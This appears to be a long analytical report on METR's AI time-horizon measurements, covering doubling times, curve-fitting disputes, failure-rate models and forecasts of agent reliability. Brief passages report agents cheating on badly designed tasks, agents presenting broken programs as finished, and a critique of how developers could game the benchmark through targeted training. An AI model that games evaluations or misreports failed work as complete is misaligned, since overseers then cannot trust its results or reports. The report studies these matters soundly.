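The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. METR saw no use in fitting a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

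METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, revised the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could cheat on them easily. Recent progress looked faster on the new set:

| Period covered | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
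|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old margin of error. The recent speed-up appears on both sets of tasks, but its size depends on which tasks METR included.

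METR also replaced the software that runs its tests and compared the old and new systems on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the old system and 164 on the new one, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These differences were small compared with the margins of error. Only GPT-4o and o3 had success rates that differed significantly between the systems, and both did better on the old one.

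The bigger difficulty was a shortage of hard tasks just as agents were getting good enough for a full day's work. METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of them, down from six in the original set, and relied on estimates for the others.

These are the horizons of some leading models, with METR's January figures for all except Opus 4.6:

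| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
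| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR first published a figure for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements. METR had meant to find the curve that made the observed results most likely, but its calculation also included a penalty, which statisticians use to keep a model from fitting noise. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

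The figure of about 12 hours comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after the correction. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take it literally, because there were few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans more than three and a half doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

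The interval is so wide, and extends much further above the estimate than below it, because Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the test could measure. To estimate a 50% horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks that the agent usually fails and many that it usually completes. With few failures on the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the fitted curve there, and a handful of results can raise the upper limit by days.

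When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The chart could still show that a model was very capable, but no longer whether one such model was twice as capable as another. METR had also not published time horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record.

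Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons double every four months, these tasks would become too easy to measure agents' limits soon after METR finished timing people on them.

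### The update of 20 November 2026

METR extended its scale in the autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

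Task length had continued to grow exponentially. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That length is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

The figure fits the faster of METR's earlier trends. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months, the original rate, and about 54 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is much closer to the second. It is also at the top of what Cotra expected in January 2026, when she forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

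It's less clear that growth sped up again during 2026. The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, and roughly four months was the later rate for models released since 2023. Both news accounts attribute the four-month figure to the original chart, and compared with that figure, 3.6 months would be a slight acceleration. But on the January tasks, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was already 89 days, or 2.9 months, which makes 3.6 months slower. The safest conclusion is that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continued on longer tasks.

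*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quotes an indirect estimate of the horizon at 80% success, made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, into METR's units. The estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam quotes it to dispute it, because companies' records of their own agents' work show far shorter horizons.

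The reconstruction also fits poorly with METR's update. With a β of 1, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 hours, well over two working weeks. For the 50% horizon to be 40 hours, β would have to be about 3.4, which means agents would complete almost all tasks of a day or less but fail at most two-week tasks. Either the conversion gives too high a figure, or "about a work week" understates what the best models can do. If β is nearer 1, a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of about ten hours.

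The other new part of the update tests judgment. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Agents might therefore improve quickly at tasks METR can score automatically and much more slowly at other tasks.

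In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment.

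These statements are mostly compatible. A design can approach or just reach an acceptable standard and still not be one a researcher would choose to run. Only the claim that no model met the standard is hard to reconcile with METR's own phrase, "borderline above". The evidence therefore suggests that models made a real improvement within a year but had not yet produced an evaluation METR wanted to use. For someone deciding whether to delegate this kind of work, that shortfall matters more than the improvement.

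In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such scoring takes little time and needs no tools, so errors piling up over a long run can't explain the weakness. This suggests that length is only one of the things that make a task hard for an agent. A person may be able to leave an agent alone for a week with a well-specified program and still have to check its one-page assessment.

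Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. METR can add up a thousand runs when scoring is automatic, but an expert has to read each answer to these tasks, and experts may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on the study of agent reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

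### How much the curve and the clock affect the result

Critics had questioned the statistics well before the November update. *How to game the METR plot*, written when METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths most important for comparing models at the time. Solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon significantly. A company that wanted a higher result could collect training material on machine learning and cybersecurity, the subjects of many of those tasks.

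METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only hosting companies that agree not to store the data. Developers therefore can't easily train on those tasks, though they can still train on similar ones. Such training may make an agent more useful for machine learning and cybersecurity, but the horizon would then overstate its improvement at other tasks.

The shape of the curve is another assumption. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* finds no strong theoretical reason why success should follow a logistic curve. Alexander Barry, who examined the question for METR, found that the logistic predicted held-out results at least as well as the alternatives, but that other reasonable curves gave substantially different horizons. Both findings can be true because the best models' horizons lie at task lengths with few tasks, where curves that agree closely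 at other lengths can diverge.

The 80% horizon, the published figure that comes closest to measuring dependability, is also sensitive to how the runs are analysed. Barry built a separate model from much the same runs and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading AI models of late 2025. He thought his choice of data might explain part of the gap, and most of his figures fell within the margin of error.

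In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian tested a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that every tenfold increase in human time is the same increase in difficulty for an agent. He replaced this rule with a spline, a flexible line made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data. He combined the spline with item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The data covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

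Among tasks of between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

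Fithian's result weakens the evidence for fast progress before 2025 and, if anything, strengthens it for the period since. The horizon doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and about three of those doublings lie in the flat range. The choice of units therefore explains part of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, and part of the 89-day doubling time, which covers models that were still crossing that range. Doublings above 30 minutes required more real improvement. If models had improved at a constant pace, the horizon would have risen quickly through the flat range and its growth would then have slowed noticeably, but it kept doubling every few months.

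Fithian's flat region lies far below the horizons of current models, so correcting for it would change today's figures little. But it shows that human time can be a poor guide to difficulty over a wide range without this being visible in the headline trend. He recommends reading horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as METR and others add longer tasks. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks of a week or more, where there is little data to detect it.

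METR's calculation treats the time a human takes to complete each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one expert's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

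The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. Such an error also has a limited effect on forecasts. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date on which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

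METR uses only successful human attempts to measure how long a task takes, which creates a known bias. If three experts try a task and only the quickest finishes, METR records the quickest expert's time. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points to a bias in the other direction, because its experts lack the background knowledge an employee would have and so take longer. Nobody has shown which bias is larger, and the answer depends on whether the agent will replace a freelancer or an experienced member of staff.

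Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they would change the doubling time. For example, if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. The measured horizons of newer models, which depend on those tasks, would then be too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. The analysis couldn't test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

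The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. A forecaster can reasonably assume that the horizon for tidy software tasks doubles about every four months, at least up to 2026. The estimates are much less useful to an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular eight-hour job, since they could be off by a factor of two even without counting the differences between the job and METR's tasks.

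### People fail at long tasks too

The horizon relates an agent's success rate to the time taken by people who succeeded. Some of the experts METR paid failed, and on some tasks none of them succeeded, so an agent with a 50% success rate is not necessarily half as good as a person.

A reader commenting on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* asks what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% or 80% chance of completing a year-long task. Someone who fails might be unable to do it even in ten years, or might just need 14 months. The difference seldom matters on a short task, because a competent person nearly always finishes. Over a year, plans fail, requirements change and people misjudge what is possible.

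No single success rate represents human-level performance at every task length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professional completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 60% of forty-hour tasks. An agent that completes 80% of the one-hour tasks meets the stricter of METR's two standards but is four times as likely as the professional to fail, while an agent that completes 60% of the forty-hour tasks misses that standard but matches the professional. To compare agents with people, METR would also have to plot people's success rates by task length and find the lengths at which the agent's curve is higher.

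METR's existing records would probably make people look worse than they are. Its experts worked quickly on unfamiliar problems, whereas an employee can ask a colleague for help or negotiate a later deadline. People also tend to know when they are stuck and to tell someone. If an engineer reports after two days that a job won't work, a manager can plan around that. An agent that hands in a broken program as finished causes far more trouble, although a success rate counts both as failures.

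The argument also affects the forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder was an 80% horizon of one year. If skilled people would complete fewer than 80% of year-long projects as METR defines them, an agent would have to be more reliable than the engineers it would replace to meet that threshold. A lower success rate on such projects could be enough if an automated coder only needs to match those engineers, and agents would reach that rate sooner on the same trend in horizons.

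## How the date moves when more than half the attempts must succeed

When an agent's 50% horizon reaches eight hours, it fails half of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Anyone who wants to leave it alone with such a task has to wait until it succeeds more often, and the wait depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple rule for that decline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He has since given up the rule's central assumption, but it is still the easiest way to see why requiring high reliability can push a date back by years.

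### A constant chance of failing

Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, however much of the task it has already done. An agent that gets through one hour of such work half the time would get through two hours a quarter of the time and three hours an eighth of the time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

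chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Setting this chance to *p* and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*p* horizon = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(1/2)

For 80% success, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.32, or about a third. This matches the result of multiplying the odds: an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one task has a 51% chance (0.8³) of completing three in a row. The last two columns of the table show how much later each stricter horizon reaches a given length than the 50% horizon does, first at METR's original doubling time and then at its latest.

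| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 66 months | 34 months |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine of required reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. Returning to the previous length takes 3.3 doublings, which is almost two years at the original pace and one year at the most recent pace.

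The rule is the constant-error formula for a chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Ord found that the rule's curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents failed at one subtask in a chain and seldom recovered.

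### GPT-5 as a test of the rule

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Under the half-life rule, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, so the measured 80% horizon was little more than half the predicted length.

Other models' 80% horizons were also shorter than a constant chance of failure would imply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found them four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant chance of failure makes them 3.1 times shorter. Ord had compared his rule with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and he reasonably attributed the difference to noise. Noise is a less likely explanation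 when many models fall below the prediction.

The disagreement grows at higher success rates. For a 99% horizon, the half-life rule divides 137 minutes by 69, which gives two minutes. METR's logistic curve also needs the steepness β, which follows from the two published horizons:

β = ln(4) / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.815

99% horizon = 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 0.5 minutes

GPT-5's 99% horizon was therefore two minutes on one curve and half a minute on the other. Both figures are extrapolations.

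### Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard

If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would have had a roughly even chance on each task near its 50% horizon and would have passed all six runs on only about one task in 64. METR found that it passed every run on about a third of these tasks and failed every run on another third, so its success depended largely on the task and much less on luck during the run.

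A mixture of easy and hard tasks alone can produce a gap like GPT-5's. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. These numbers are invented, and the risk of failure per minute is constant within each kind of task. Across all tasks, the agent has a 50% horizon of 97 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about a fifth as long, at about 20 minutes, because even a short task may be a hard one. On eight-hour tasks, however, it succeeds 29% of the time, compared with 3% for an agent with a single half-life of 97 minutes.

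The mixture also matters to users. A user who can recognise the easy tasks in advance can give this agent jobs of more than three hours and expect 80% success. Without that ability, the user has to keep to jobs of 20 minutes or less to expect the same success rate. Learning to sort tasks would therefore let this user delegate jobs nine times as long, with no improvement in the agent.

Ord had mentioned the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote. He withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

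chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and *k* sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. A *k* of 1 gives the half-life rule, and a *k* below 1 means the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and this barely changed as models improved. People had a *k* of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. In METR's first set of results, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk had been constant, their success rate at twelve hours would have been 6%, but it was still above 20%.

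A Weibull curve drawn through GPT-5's two published horizons has a *k* of 0.67 and a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, half that of the logistic curve. Ord reports a much larger gap, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic's. The two curves fit the data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

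Ord's new title claims more than the data support, because a falling curve doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. In the invented mixture, the risk never falls within any task, but it appears to fall in the combined curve because most of the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that when β is below 1, as it was for GPT-5, the same horizon curve can come from tasks in which the risk stays constant, falls or rises.

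Repeated runs contain some of the missing information. Zhao shows that if the risk is constant within each task, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon, however much tasks differ in difficulty. An analysis of METR's runs that Zhao cites found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Taken at face value, this means that the risk rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's conclusion, and that requiring repeated success shortens the horizon less than the half-life rule implies, because an agent that has passed a task once will probably pass it again.

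The inference about rising risk also depends on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. This can't be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length.

### Experiments that vary the length

Zhao tested the assumption with arithmetic exercises of 24 and 48 steps, where each shorter exercise was the first half of a longer one. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplied the last result by a number from one list and added a number from the other, and a program checked every step. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times on each of 100 exercises at both lengths.

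Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps of an exercise right in 697 of 800 runs when the exercise ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The drop recurred with new exercises and other settings. It was larger in a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the exercise had 96 steps. The longer lists in the instructions caused most of Qwen3-8B's decline and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. A long assignment can therefore make an agent's early work worse just by giving it more to read.

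The risk of error also rose during the run. If it had stayed the same in the second half of the 48-step exercise as in the first, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that were correct throughout would have been about 50 percentage points higher. This is direct evidence that an agent's risk can rise, but it comes from small models doing arithmetic without tools, so it doesn't show how often this happens in software work.

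Sinha and colleagues found that models that don't reason before answering tend to err more after seeing their own mistakes. Zhao's result adds a second cause of decline. Both of Zhao's models reason before answering, and Zhao counted each run as correct only up to its first mistake, so earlier wrong answers can't explain the drop. Reasoning seems to protect a model from the effects of seeing its own errors but not from the effects of a longer task.

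The half-life rule describes some tasks fairly well and others poorly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline for each of 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decline, in which each added step multiplies the success rate by the same fraction, fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed. An agent that fails this way has 50% and 99% horizons of nearly the same length, so it would become highly reliable at a task soon after it could do the task at all. The kind of task affected how steeply success declined almost as much as the model did.

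*Beyond pass@1*, dated April 2026, covers tasks closer to office work. Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths: up to five minutes of human time, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. A short software task was to repair one function, while a very long one might be to move a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs.

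Scores fell a lot with task length in software engineering but hardly at all in document processing. One likely reason is that a task that takes a person a long time doesn't always take an agent much work. A person may need hours to read five long specifications that an agent can open with a few commands, and Khanal and colleagues recorded the expected number of tool calls separately for this reason. An employer whose long tasks are mostly reading might therefore see far less decline than METR's software results suggest.

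Some models also moved several places in the ranking between the medium and the longest tasks, so a test of half-hour jobs is a poor way to choose an agent for half-day ones. Khanal and colleagues also measured how much each model's success rate varied from task to task. The variance was at least 2.37 times as large on long tasks as on short ones for the strongest models, but at most 1.26 times as large for middling models. They interpret the larger increase as a sign of ability. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, while the long ones include some it can do and some it can't. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on METR's tasks.

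The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to aimless behaviour. They detect it by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five steps. They suggest that strong models melt down more because they attempt more ambitious plans. The detector is crude, since an agent may also use many tools in quick succession when it starts a sensible new plan, and the detector would miss an agent stuck repeating a single command. A scaffold that gave agents a memory of earlier events, intended to help on long tasks, did not improve any of the ten models' scores on those tasks.

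### Turning the ratios into dates

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate and the curves keep their slope, the wait for any horizon is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(length wanted / horizon now)

On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. At that doubling rate, the 50% horizon would reach eight hours (480 minutes) after 1.8 doublings, in April 2026, and the 80% horizon after 4.3 doublings, in February 2027.

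The 99% horizon needed the most growth, almost ten doublings from half a minute, which gives a date of early 2029. The half-life rule gives a starting horizon of two minutes, which would bring the date forward to June 2028. The Weibull curve gives 14 seconds, which would delay it to July 2029. Across the three curves, the horizon varies by a factor of eight but the date by only 13 months, because exponential growth covers a factor of eight in three doublings.

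Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has already provided a test of part of this forecast. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, twice what the trend from GPT-5 implied for that month. Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, compared with the 66 minutes the trend implied. In the six months after GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. METR changed its tasks and corrected its curve fitting during that time, so some of the difference may come from the method.

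The 99% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 19 seconds on METR's curve, shorter than GPT-5's. This is probably because the fitted slope, which has an enormous effect at 99%, was shallower for Opus 4.6. A much stronger model is unlikely to have become worse at very short tasks. Barry also fitted a version in which all models share one slope, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other curves he compared. In that version, Opus 4.6 has horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50%, 1 hour 36 minutes at 80% and two minutes at 99%.

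According to Faisal's account of METR's update, the best models could complete tasks of about a working week by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the slopes of earlier models give a range for the horizons at higher success rates. The table shows when the horizon would reach eight hours from each starting point.

| Starting point | 80% horizon at the start | Eight hours at 80% | 99% horizon at the start | Eight hours at 99% |
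|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 minutes | February 2027 | 29 seconds | early 2029 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, its own slope | 70 minutes | February 2027 | 19 seconds | late 2029 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, shared slope | 1 hour 36 minutes | December 2026 | 2 minutes | late 2028 |
| One-week horizon, November 2026, GPT-5's slope | 7.3 hours | December 2026 | 8.5 minutes | August 2028 |
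| One-week horizon, November 2026, Opus 4.6's slope | 3.9 hours | March 2027 | 1 minute | July 2029 |

The dates for 80% agree well, given how different their starting points are. On tidy software tasks that take a person a working day, agents reached 50% success by February 2026 and should reach 80% at about the end of 2026 or soon after. They should reach 99% between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2029, two and a half years or more after reaching 50%. A forecast that agents would become reliable in 2026 is therefore roughly right for the 80% standard but years too early for the 99% one.

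The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that Naam disputes also looks too high by this calculation. The horizon was 70 minutes in February, so it would have had to double every month and a half to reach 26.7 hours by September, far faster than anything METR has measured.

Shorter tasks reach each standard sooner. With the one-week horizon and GPT-5's slope, one-hour tasks reach 99% success in autumn 2027. The employer in the earlier example can stop reviewing four-hour tasks once fewer than about 1.1% of attempts fail, which would happen in spring 2028 on the same assumptions, or in early 2029 with Opus 4.6's slope.

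### What would break the calculation

All of these dates assume a constant slope, which is the part of METR's curve that the data determine least well. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when an agent fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes much shallower. Barry showed the size of this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only turned failures into passes.

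Errors in the human times also flatten the slope. Barry estimated that 80% of individual experts' times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the guessed times within a factor of four. If METR lists a hard four-hour task as one hour long, an agent's failure at it looks like a failure at a short task. To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. The 99% horizon would then be about 70 seconds, nearly four times as long as without the correction. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that METR's curve makes high reliability look further away than it is.

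The same may follow from Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A 99% horizon that reaches this range should cross it quickly. If the horizon is now 8.5 minutes, jumping straight to 30 minutes would bring the date forward by about six months.

Evidence of a lasting change in slope is mixed. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, an online post written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, one reader thought that 80% horizons had grown quickly while companies were expanding reinforcement learning, then returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3. If so, the wait for 80% success would be longer than the 50% trend implies. Others replied that measurement noise had probably inflated the latest 50% horizons, and reported that some METR staff agreed. Both explanations fit the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

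The wait could suddenly get shorter if agents became better at fixing their own mistakes. Under the half-life rule, an agent that learned to fix nine in ten of the errors that now ruin its runs would fail at a tenth of the current rate, and every horizon would become ten times longer. At the latest pace, that much progress takes a year. The gain would be smaller if, as the GPT-5 results suggest, most failures happen on tasks the agent can't do at all, because noticing a mistake doesn't help an agent that lacks the skill to correct it.

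The growth rate matters most for the 99% date because that date is the furthest away. The post on METR's horizons forecast that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer multiply it cheaply. With that slowdown, starting from the one-week horizon and using GPT-5's slope, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in spring 2030. METR's November measurement showed no sign of this slowdown.

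Growth could also speed up. METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the doubling time of horizons halved to 1.8 months, the horizon at 99% success would reach eight hours in October 2027. METR's finding concerns general capability at one company, so inferring a halved doubling time from it is a large step. Outsiders also can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

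### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. An accurate 99% horizon would need many more tasks. At present those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes it harder to time people doing them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve and on any faulty tasks in the set.

To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at tasks of a given length, a tester needs to see it complete about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't be enough, because an agent tends to pass or fail the same task consistently. METR's January set had only 228 tasks across all lengths. Having one person complete each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours. If faulty scoring made three of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score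 99%.

At this level it also matters whether an agent can ever succeed at easy tasks every time. One of Barry's alternative curves has a ceiling of 99.5%, because research on human error suggests that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. An agent with that ceiling could not reach 99.9% on tasks of any length, so it would have no 99.9% horizon. Ord's schedule, in which each additional nine of reliability takes a fixed number of doublings, would stop at that ceiling until developers dealt with failures unrelated to task length, such as misread instructions or tool crashes.

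METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the ones it measures. The half-life rule supports this, because halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate. The early data in METR's 2025 paper fit this expectation, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. But similar growth at 50% and 80% is weak evidence about 99%, where rare accidents matter more than hard tasks. Even if the 99% horizon doubles just as fast, an agent that starts with a 99% horizon of one minute needs almost nine doublings to reach eight hours.

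## Princeton's tests of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

METR's horizons show how often agents succeed at tasks of a given length, but not whether an agent would get the same result twice or notice that it had failed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured both directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They scored 15 models on twelve metrics and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The final version, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds models released up to May 2026 and corrects an error in the main measure of consistency.

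The results support part of this conclusion. Agents still get different results on different runs, and most are poor at telling which of their answers are wrong. But the overall score hides some progress, because an agent that fails every time scores as well for consistency as one that succeeds every time.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues explain why the engineering definition of reliability, failure-free operation for a stated time under stated conditions, doesn't yet work for agents. The definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, which is unclear when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. It also requires a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions, but an agent may encounter any web page or instruction, and the software around it keeps changing.

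The Princeton researchers identified four properties that aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries all require: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then chose metrics for each one.

| Dimension | What it means for an agent | Example from engineering | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It repeats a task with the same result, similar steps and similar cost | US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave deterministically | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
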